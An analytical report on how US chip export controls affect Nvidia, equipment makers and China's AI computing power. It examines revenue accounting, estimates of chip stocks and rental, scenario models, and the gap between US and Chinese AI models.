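For the quarter to January 2027, Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, and assumes no revenue from data-centre processors in China (Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026)). That 3% is $3.9 billion, more than Nvidia's licensed China sales in the previous quarter, so the company could lose or regain sales of that size without missing its forecast.

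### Why $23.7 billion of sales appeared in Singapore

Until late 2025, Nvidia reported revenue by billing location, meaning where it sent the invoice. If an American cloud company ordered chips for a data centre in Texas through its purchasing office in Singapore, Nvidia would have counted the sale as Singaporean, even though the chips never went there. Nvidia now uses the location of the customer's headquarters, so it would count the same sale as American.

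Stock Analysis' *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA)* (2026) gives the older figures. For the year to January 2025, the two methods produce very different results:

| | By billing location | By headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| China, including Hong Kong | $17.1 billion | $25.0 billion |
| Singapore | $23.7 billion | At most $4.4 billion |

(Nvidia does not list Singapore separately under the headquarters method. The $4.4 billion is its revenue from all countries other than the United States, Taiwan and China.)

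Most of the revenue that Nvidia billed to Singapore had an ordinary explanation, though the amount looks suspicious because Singapore is near China. In the quarter to July 2025, Nvidia billed $10.1 billion there, about 22% of its revenue, and said that it almost always shipped the products elsewhere. Fortune (2025) reports that US-based customers accounted for 99% of the revenue from controlled data-centre processors billed to Singapore. The other 1% was at most $101 million, or about 4,000 chips at $25,000 each.

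That does not rule out smuggling, because Nvidia's figures describe only its direct customers. Nvidia sells chips to Supermicro, an American company, so it counts those sales as American even if someone later diverts the servers to China. Counting sales by headquarters also leaves companies such as Megaspeed out of the China total, because they are based elsewhere, even when their customers are Chinese.

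Taiwan's figure is similarly misleading, because many of the companies that build servers from Nvidia's chips are Taiwanese. Taiwanese companies accounted for $42.3 billion of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026. Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from them came from end customers in the United States and Europe. The other 24% could be worth up to about $10 billion, and Nvidia does not say which countries those end customers were in.

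The change of method also creates a false trend in some databases. Stock Analysis shows Nvidia's China revenue rising from $17.1 billion to $19.7 billion in the year to January 2026, a 15% increase. The earlier figure is based on billing location and the later one on customers' headquarters. Measured by headquarters in both years, China revenue fell by 21%.

### Equipment makers can sell more after a rule

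A licence requirement can almost immediately stop Nvidia from selling a chip to China. Equipment makers such as ASML and Applied Materials can usually still sell older models to Chinese factories, and they deliver machines months after receiving an order. Their China revenue can therefore rise after a government announces new controls.

Suppose a Chinese company orders a machine from ASML in January, the Dutch government announces a control in March, and ASML delivers the machine in August, just before the control takes effect. ASML records the revenue after the announcement, although the customer decided to buy before it. The early buying visible in Dutch customs data would also have raised ASML's revenue, so sales could have risen in 2023 even if the control later prevented many purchases.

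Another reason Applied Materials' accounts differ from customs data is that they include machines from its Asian factories. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* cites figures from another research group, Silverado Policy Accelerator, showing that the United States exported $5.9 billion of equipment to China in 2023, down from $6.4 billion a year earlier. An American company's China revenue could have risen in the same year. If its sales to China went from $60 million to $55 million for machines shipped from the United States, and from $20 million to $40 million for machines shipped from Singapore, its US exports would fall by 8% while its China revenue rose by 19%.

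A company's accounts are a better source than customs data for measuring its losses, but customs data are better for identifying which country's factories gained or lost business. Neither source shows whether the Chinese buyer received the machine it wanted or settled for an older one.

### How revenue can grow while a company loses sales

Nvidia's total revenue rose by 65% in the year to January 2026, even though its China revenue fell. The growth does not show that the controls cost it nothing, because the company might have grown faster without them. Some invented figures show the difference:

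| | Before the rule | After, with the rule | After, without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales to China | 20 | 10 | 35 |
| Sales elsewhere | 80 | 140 | 140 |
| Total | 100 | 150 | 175 |

The company's revenue grows by 50%, even though the rule costs it 25. That loss is larger than the fall of 10 in its sales to China because those sales would have grown without the rule.

This assumes that the company could have made enough chips to meet all demand. If it could make only 155 worth of chips, it would have had to turn away some customers without the rule, so the rule would cost it only 5. Kress's argument about Nvidia's order backlog depends on a supply limit like this.

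Nvidia reported supply constraints in its July filing, but it also increased its commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter. As that capacity becomes available, Nvidia will have fewer waiting customers to replace Chinese ones, so lost demand in China will be more likely to reduce its revenue.

Nvidia's estimated revenue loss in China for the year to January 2026 depends heavily on how Chinese demand would otherwise have changed. If revenue there had stayed at the previous year's $25.0 billion, it would have been $5.4 billion higher than it was. If it had grown as fast as Nvidia's revenue elsewhere, it would have reached $46.6 billion, $26.9 billion more than the actual figure. Neither estimate includes sales that the 2022 and 2023 rules had already prevented.

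Jensen Huang gave an even higher estimate, putting the Chinese market for Nvidia's data-centre processors at about $50 billion a year, according to VectorShift's summary of the company's results for the quarter to October 2025. Huang knew the customers well, but he was also campaigning against the controls. His figure is for sales Nvidia might make if it could offer more competitive products, which depends on both the Chinese and US governments.

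### Do lost sales reduce research?

Critics of the controls worry that American companies will spend less on research if they lose Chinese customers. In *Collateral Damage*, CSIS describes, as a worst case, a "death spiral" in which lower revenue leads to less research, then worse products, then even lower revenue. The paper's main evidence of lost revenue is the New York Fed study, which it wrongly treats as measuring the October 2022 rule.

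Nvidia spent $7.1 billion on research in the quarter to July 2026, 64% more than a year earlier. Revenue grew even faster, so research spending fell from 9.2% to about 7.3% of revenue. An analyst could use the same accounts to claim that research was booming or that Nvidia was neglecting it.

CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* looks at the 30 companies in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, a share index of large chip companies, as of September 2024. Andreas Schumacher, who did the study, used what managers told investors on earnings calls to decide whether Huawei's listing in 2019 or the October 2022 rule had affected each company. He then compared total research spending in the two years before and after each event, giving every company equal weight:

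| | Affected companies | Unaffected companies |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending after Huawei's listing | About +30% | About +30% |
| Patent filings after Huawei's listing | +21% | +12% |
| Research spending after the October 2022 rule | +68% | +27% |

Schumacher also found no case of managers telling investors that the controls had reduced innovation. He concludes that there is no substantial evidence of harm. (The study's introduction also credits companies affected by the 2022 rule with a larger rise in patents, but Schumacher later explains that those patents were not yet public.)

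The AI boom, rather than the controls, may explain why research spending grew by 68% at the affected companies and 27% in the comparison group. The October 2022 rule targeted AI chips and advanced equipment, so the affected companies were those that gained most from the boom. If the boom would have raised their research spending by 75% without the rule, then the rule reduced that spending, even though it still grew faster than the comparison group's. Schumacher acknowledges the boom as a likely explanation, along with government subsidies and the companies' large profits.

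The study could also have missed losses because a company that shrank after losing Chinese customers might no longer have been in the index by September 2024. The study is fairly good evidence against an immediate collapse in research at leading chip companies, but it cannot rule out a smaller loss.

ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* asks what would happen if American companies lost the whole Chinese chip market. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, starts with worldwide chip sales of $630.5 billion in 2024. It estimates that China bought 24% of these chips and that American companies supplied 50.7% of China's purchases:

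$630.5 billion × 24% × 50.7% = $76.7 billion

The widely quoted first-year loss of $77 billion is an estimate of what American companies sold to China in 2024. ITIF assumes they lose all of those sales and sell none of the chips to anyone else. In other scenarios, it assumes losses of 50%, 25% and 10%, with the 10% case representing restrictions on listed companies.

ITIF estimates the effect on research spending by multiplying the lost sales by 17.7%, the share of revenue that American chip companies spent on research in 2024. By this estimate, research spending falls by about $14 billion, from $56 billion. ITIF calls the estimate conservative because companies generally spend a smaller share of revenue on research when revenue falls. But Nvidia's recent accounts suggest that research spending changes by a smaller percentage than revenue. If that also held in a downturn, companies would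 cut research by less than ITIF estimates, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one company during a boom.

ITIF assigns the lost sales to other countries' companies according to their existing market shares. South Korean companies gain $20.6 billion and Chinese companies $9.1 billion. ITIF assumes that competitors have enough spare capacity and that the United States does not use the foreign direct product rule to stop them. It also assumes that American companies have the same share of China's market for every type of chip, which it acknowledges is a simplification.

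The AI boom has made the dollar figures in ITIF's model out of date. ITIF projects that, without decoupling, the whole American chip industry would have annual revenue of $396 billion after five years. Nvidia alone earned revenue at an annual rate of $463 billion in the quarter to October 2026, although that includes networking equipment and complete systems as well as chips. Losing the Chinese market now could cost American companies more than $77 billion but a smaller share of their revenue than ITIF expected.

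CSIS and ITIF can both be right, because CSIS examined leading companies under partial controls and ITIF simulated a complete break. The difference matters most for companies outside the AI boom. Nvidia can often sell a chip elsewhere if a Chinese customer cannot buy it, but a company that makes ordinary analogue chips, which process signals such as sound and temperature, may have no other buyers waiting. In ITIF's model, American companies lose $9.7 billion of analogue sales, but the actual controls on AI chips do not restrict most of those sales. A better test of the effect on research would compare companies that gained similarly from the AI boom but had sold different amounts to China.

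## From indicators to computing power and AI capability

Customs statistics, licence counts and company accounts mostly describe sales. To judge the controls' strategic effect from them, an analyst has to make three inferences, each of which depends on facts that outsiders cannot see:

| Inference | Public evidence | What outsiders cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| From chips to computing power | Sales, smuggling cases, satellite images | How many chips are running, and who rents them |
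| From computing power to models | Scores on public tests | How many chips each model needed, and how much it learned from other models |
| From models to advantage | Company revenue, purchase records | Military use and gains in productivity |

### Adding up China's computing power

In April 2026 ChinaTalk estimated China's total by adding the chips that Chinese companies had bought legally, made at home, smuggled in and rented abroad:

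| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Diverted chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Remote access | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The range for the total is probably too wide, because its ends match the sums of the four low figures and the four high ones. All four estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction for the total to reach either end. If their errors are independent, a rough calculation gives a range of 2.2–4.0 million. Most of that uncertainty comes from diversion and remote access. Using Epoch AI's median for diverted chips instead would add about 200,000 to the total.

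H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic speed, so they undervalue some chips. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, more than three times as many as all its other legally imported AI chips combined, but they count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at running trained models because it has fast memory. China's total in H100-equivalents is therefore a better guide to its capacity for training models than for serving users.

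ChinaTalk also estimated China's total stock of AI chips from demand. It calculated that Chinese AI services need the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running continuously, or 431,000 if chips in service are busy 55% of the time. Training adds 128,000, bringing the number to 559,000. ChinaTalk then assumed that only 20% of the country's chips are operating at any moment, which puts the total at the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s (559,000 ÷ 0.2).

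The two methods agree almost exactly, but this is weak evidence because the last step gives a total of 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%. The calculation may also count idle time twice. If the 20% already includes idle time on chips in service, the total is about 1.7 million.

Published totals also depend on the number format. Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports that the research firm IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur forecast 2,576.5 exaflops (billion billion operations per second). That equals about 2.6 million H100s if the operations use 16-bit numbers, or 1.3 million if they use 8-bit numbers.

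More recent estimates are much higher. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put the total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in October 2026 and expects 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). In November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* put rented clusters at about 1.2 million and remote access at about a fifth of the total, which implies a total of roughly 6 million. Some of the increase since April is real growth and some comes from a new model. The estimated number of rented chips rose, but remote access fell from 36% of ChinaTalk's total to about 20% because the estimate for everything else more than doubled.

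### Why rented chips leave no trace in Chinese customs data

When a factory in Taiwan sends servers to a data centre in Malaysia, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia and Malaysia records an import. A developer in Beijing can then send its data over a network, train a model on those servers and download the result. Chinese customs officers record nothing, because no goods have entered China. The rental fee is for a service, not goods, and the money may not leave China if the developer's Singapore subsidiary pays it.

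This can badly mislead a study of the controls. If a rule led a Chinese company to cancel an order for 100,000 chips for Shenzhen and rent 100,000 in Malaysia instead, China's imports would fall by 100,000 and Malaysia's would rise by 100,000, but the company's computing power would stay the same. A difference-in-differences study that used Malaysia for comparison would count the move twice and report an effect of −200,000 chips.

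National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes demand for AI chips falling in China and rising in neighbouring countries, where companies built data centres to serve Chinese customers. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, McGuire ranks Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia among the world's eight largest importers of AI chips. But an analyst cannot simply add their imports to China's, because some of those chips serve local or American customers.

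Researchers therefore try to identify the tenants of individual data centres. ChinaTalk reports that three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, hold about 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. The evidence is often indirect. For example, DayOne, which runs the two largest of these sites, gets 69% of its revenue from an unnamed company that has a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk takes this company to be ByteDance.

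Chips rented from American cloud companies are harder to trace. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that these companies hold around 16 million H100-equivalents and notes that they do not publish how much Chinese customers use. Every 1% of this capacity rented to Chinese companies would add about 160,000 H100-equivalents to China's total. The November 2026 rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, so Chinese developers might move their work there.

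Officials may have accepted some of this ignorance in return for other benefits. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that Washington left cloud access open to protect American market share, keep leverage and watch what Chinese companies were doing. The government may therefore know more than the public. The new rule should add to its records, since National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says BIS expects exporters to document how data centres check their customers' ownership. The rule could also push Chinese companies towards middlemen whose customers are harder to identify.

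ChinaTalk measures the rule's effect by how much later Chinese companies reach a given amount of computing power in clusters of more than 2,000 chips. Every 10 percentage points of rented computing power that the rule stops would add slightly more than a month to the delay by the end of 2028, so a six-month delay would require the rule to stop a little over half of rented computing power. An exemption for systems that only recommend content could weaken the rule, because ByteDance's video service depends on such systems.

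Vacant data centres are one early sign that customers are leaving. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) cites a Bloomberg report of excess capacity in the region since the rule. Rental prices could also show a loss of access.

### Chips made in China

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would provide as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's output of 23 million H100-equivalents. At the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei's output is at most 6% of Nvidia's.

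The main limit is high-bandwidth memory, and many of the chips still rely on foreign supplies:

| Huawei chip | Output in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung memory, and memory smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled memory |

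About a third of these chips use foreign memory. That third provides around two-fifths of Huawei's computing power because the 910C is faster than the 950 models. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, so this year's output is a poor guide to what Huawei could make without foreign parts.

Epoch AI thinks that if Huawei uses only Chinese memory, its output of computing power could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Chinese memory production is growing fast, but Nvidia's chips are improving too. By 2028, Nvidia would have about 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory and get about nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, or about 99 times as much computing power in total.

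Forecasts of market share sound much more favourable to Chinese chipmakers. TrendForce (2026) expects Chinese products to take nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip market this year. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites a UBS forecast that Chinese chipmakers could supply nearly 90% of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025.

A chipmaker can have a large market share during a severe shortage. If Chinese companies buy 60 units of computing power from Nvidia and 40 from Huawei one year, then 6 from Nvidia and 54 from Huawei the next, Huawei's share rises from 40% to 90% while the total falls from 100 to 60. Revenue can also grow faster than the computing power sold. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reports that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to grow from $7.5 billion to $12 billion,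 but some of that growth may come from buyers with no access to Nvidia paying more for each unit of performance.

### What public databases cover

Satellite images give a partial check on these estimates, because large data centres need visible cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* combines such images with company disclosures and a cooling model to estimate that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than 2% of the 4.6 million estimated for China. The images show how much power a site could use, but not which chips are inside or how many are running.

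*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) presents a public database of about 500 systems that covers an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity as of March 2025. The United States has about 75% of the recorded performance and China 15%. If coverage in China is similar to coverage worldwide, the database omits 80–90% of Chinese capacity. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in Epoch AI's later data as lower bounds because they include only verified systems and China's infrastructure is opaque.

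The database also records where a machine is, not who uses it, so a rented cluster in Malaysia counts as Malaysian even if Chinese developers use all of it.

### Rhodium Group's scenarios to 2030

Estimates of America's lead range from about seven times to 25 times, depending on what they compare:

| Comparison | American lead |
|---|---|
| Chips that have ended up in each country since 2022 | About 7 times |
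| SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre and Huawei's Horinger site | About 14 times |
| Computing power for training AI | About 16 times |
| Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026 | About 25 times |

The first two ratios come from figures in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the third from the Institute for Progress and the last from Epoch AI's work on Huawei. A country can have a small share of new production and a larger share of installed chips, because it also imports chips and keeps using old ones.

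Rhodium Group compares the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. Its December 2026 study models two policies. Under the permissive one, Trump lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large US cloud providers. Under the strict one, the government enforces controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraws H200 licences. Each scenario has a version in which Chinese chip production grows slowly and one in which it grows quickly:

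| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, slow Chinese growth | Gap in 2030, fast Chinese growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If US capacity is the same under both policies, China has about 42% less computing power in 2027 under the strict policy than under the other. In 2030, the difference is 71% if Chinese chip production grows slowly and 40% if it grows quickly. Strict controls therefore reduce China's computing power most when China makes few chips itself.

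The table shows a fivefold gap under both a permissive policy with slow growth in Chinese production and a strict policy with fast growth. This is the main problem with judging the controls by the gap. If strict controls cause fast growth and permissive ones would have kept it slow, the gap in 2030 will be the same under either policy. Rhodium applies both growth rates to both policies, so its scenarios do not show whether the controls affect growth.

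The measure also counts some chips twice. If a Chinese company rents chips in Virginia, those chips count toward both America's installed base and the computing power available to China. This matters most in the permissive scenario, which relies on American cloud companies. Rhodium thinks a muddled policy somewhere between the two scenarios is most likely, and that the policy in either scenario would first need to stop smuggling and unregulated rental.

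### How far Chinese models trail

The gap between American and Chinese models is usually expressed in test scores or months of lag. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware compared the leading public models on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Artificial Analysis had recently changed the index and added tests on which Chinese models do worse, so comparing this gap with earlier ones would partly measure the change in method.

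Tom's Hardware also cites an Epoch AI estimate that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu (Z.ai), was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and gives a possible future gap of nine months. A gap in months is easier to interpret than a score, but it depends on matching a Chinese model to an earlier American one, and two models with the same overall score can differ greatly in particular skills.

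User preferences suggest a smaller gap. On Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers, the best American model scored 1,503 in March 2026 and the best Chinese one 1,464. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports this as a gap of 2.7%, but the scale has no natural zero, and adding 1,000 points to every score would reduce the percentage to 1.6%. Under the usual rating formula, a 39-point lead means that people prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Many of the questions users ask may be too easy to separate the best models. In a joint US–UK test, Moonshot's Kimi K3 performed significantly worse than recent American models on cyber tasks, which matter more for national security.

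### Why a gap of months does not mean the controls failed

The Institute for Progress estimates that America's 16-fold advantage in training would give it a lead of about 13 months if Chinese developers did not use distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). Heffernan reports that distillation cuts this lead by about half, to around 6.5 months.

These figures imply that even very effective controls would change the observed gap only slightly. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months if the relationship is steady. Strict enforcement in Rhodium's scenario raises the computing gap from 6 to 12 times in 2027, which is one doubling. It would add 3.25 months to the lead, or about 1.6 months if distillation still removed half. Since current estimates of the gap differ by several months, an analyst could easily miss such a change. (Rhodium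 counts all computing power and the Institute for Progress only training, so this is a rough guide.)

The controls explain only part of the computing gap. Chan, a Brookings Institution researcher, told Congress that Chinese AI companies also have much less capital than American ones. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that large American technology companies would invest about $764 billion in 2026, mainly in AI infrastructure, while China's would invest about $102 billion. This 7.5-to-1 ratio is close to the ratio of installed chips. Chinese companies might have invested more if they could have bought better chips, but a large gap would probably exist even without controls.

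Better algorithms help developers who are behind reach an older level of performance more cheaply. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) cites a more than 280-fold fall between November 2022 and October 2024 in the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT. A Chinese developer can therefore match last year's American models with far fewer chips. Computing power still matters, because American developers can use many of the same improvements to move further ahead.

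Chips also stay useful long after a rule stops their sale. The Institute for Progress found that developers have kept using older generations to train leading models for roughly four years. The H800s that China bought before October 2023 could therefore have contributed to leading models in 2026. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are thought to hold large stockpiles of advanced Nvidia chips, according to Hindustan Times.

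The cause of the latest delays is hard to identify. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Zhipu's GLM-5.5 missed its expected November release and that the remote-access rule could push it into 2027. But Zhipu should have finished most of the training for a November release before the rule took effect. The rule therefore explains further delay better than it explains the missed date, although some customers may have lost access earlier.

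American companies have also been making distillation harder in recent months. If the gap widens in 2027, the new rule and these efforts will both be plausible causes. Lin quotes Chan's view that the two affect different stages of training. Less distillation should slow the small updates between flagship models, while less computing power should delay the large initial training runs for new ones. Comparing the dates of both kinds of release would be more informative than measuring the overall gap.

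### Did the controls push China towards open models?

Jin and colleagues examined whether Chinese developers turned to open models, which anyone can download and modify, around four US policy dates. They counted forks, which are developers' copies of a software project on GitHub. Forks per project rose by 0.143 a week for Chinese projects and 0.012 for American ones. The difference of 0.131 is about one extra fork per project every eight weeks.

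After the October 2022 rule, research in China also shifted towards methods that save computing power. Both findings fit the idea that scarcity encouraged efficient, open models, but other events could have produced them. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after that rule, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V3 model in the same month as the December 2024 controls. Either release could have increased interest in open models without any change in US policy.

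The location data is also weak, because GitHub does not verify where its users live and many leave their profile location blank. Chinese developers may also work abroad or use an employer's account. Jin and colleagues describe the result both as a change among Chinese developers and as a change in forks of China-associated projects. These are different, because an American who copies a Chinese project adds to its forks.

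If location errors stayed constant, they would mostly blur the difference between the countries. But a change in who reported a location around the policy dates could create a false effect. Repeating the analysis using only developers with a confirmed employer would help test for this. Even then, forks measure interest in a model rather than its capability.

### From models to military or economic advantage

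There is very little public evidence about military use. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) describes a contract to supply four A100s to a state communications institute and a Shanghai Maritime University tender for two A800s and ten gaming cards. The university has supplied a marine design institute, but the hardware in this tender was for remote control of a container terminal. Such records can show that restricted chips reach institutions with possible defence links, but not whether the chips improved a weapon. Secret programmes are also unlikely to publish their tenders.

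Economic evidence is better but gives conflicting impressions. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Yet Heffernan notes that Chinese models often process the most text on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many companies' models. Chinese models are cheaper, and companies can run the open ones without paying their developers, so revenue understates how widely people use them. Neither figure measures how much productive work the models do.

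### The case that controls preserve a lead

The best argument for the controls rests on manufacturing. Epoch AI expects that Chinese factories, without the most advanced lithography machines, will remain unable to make chips denser than a 5-nanometre equivalent until at least the end of the decade. Huawei's chips would trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, argues in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem* that privileged access to chips is an important reason American companies lead in AI.

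Licensing decisions could quickly weaken that advantage. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that the H200 is over six times as powerful as the H20. An H200 matches an H100 in arithmetic speed, so the nearly 879,000 chips Washington approved by May 2026 would provide about as much computing power as Huawei's entire output this year.

CNAS (2025) predicts that the capability gap will widen if technical trends continue and the controls increasingly bind. The evidence so far is mixed, because the gap on one index has grown but the index itself has changed. The case for the controls will be considerably weaker if the gap stays near six months through 2028 while America's computing advantage grows and distillation becomes much harder. It will also be weaker if Chinese developers can train equally good models on Chinese chips alone.

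Supporters have not agreed on how large a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington and got no clear answer. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* describes one exception, a proposal by John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on China, to cap China's computing power at 10% of America's. In Rhodium's scenarios, only strict enforcement keeps China within that cap in 2027, and even strict enforcement fails to do so in 2030 if Chinese production grows quickly.

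### The case that controls speed up self-reliance

The controls bring Huawei customers who help pay for its new designs and software. Alibaba is already training its next Qwen models on its own chips. In The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, Zhang Yi of the research firm iiMedia predicts that the move to Chinese technology will become irreversible once domestic hardware and software work well together. If so, American companies could lose the Chinese market permanently even if the controls are temporary.

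Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, makes a related argument that China can compensate for weaker chips by connecting more of them. ChinaTalk replies that his figures for Chinese production include chips for cars and appliances, which are useless for training AI. China would also need more chips to connect, and Huawei makes about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia.

Weak demand may no longer be limiting Chinese chipmakers. The memory maker CXMT can use only about a fifth of its high-bandwidth memory output, according to Hindustan Times. Revenue from more orders can fund improvements, but foreign equipment remains hard to get. Controls on finished chips may therefore encourage Chinese production while controls on equipment and memory hold it back. Studies of restricted firms' research do not establish which effect is larger.

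Beijing restricted licensed H200s so that companies would buy domestic chips, which is evidence against the idea that American sales would keep China dependent. The Chinese government would probably have supported Huawei under looser export controls too. The self-reliance argument will look weak if Huawei remains at around 1% of Nvidia's output through 2028 despite having almost guaranteed customers, and much stronger if Chinese production grows faster than it did before the controls and no longer depends on stockpiled or smuggled parts.

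### The case that American companies bear the cost

Critics can point to immediate commercial losses, while the strategic benefits remain uncertain. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* cites these losses, smuggling and inconsistent enforcement by allies as reasons to doubt the controls' long-term effect. The estimated $130 billion fall in suppliers' market value is poor evidence of lasting harm, but equipment makers do have substantial sales at stake in China. KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* reports that Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA each made more than 30% of their sales there in fiscal 2025.

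Chinese companies may still lose more. Smaller AI developers such as Zhipu and Moonshot have no other profitable business and need new models to attract investors. Lin cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations who said that losing all its overseas computing power could lengthen the time between its major releases from about six months to more than a year. Nvidia, by contrast, says it can sell the chips elsewhere.

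If Chinese developers faced long delays while American companies' revenue and research spending changed little, that would be evidence against the claim that most of the harm from export controls falls on Americans. The claim would be much stronger if American toolmakers lost market share in China while Chinese factories kept expanding their output of advanced chips with other suppliers' machines.
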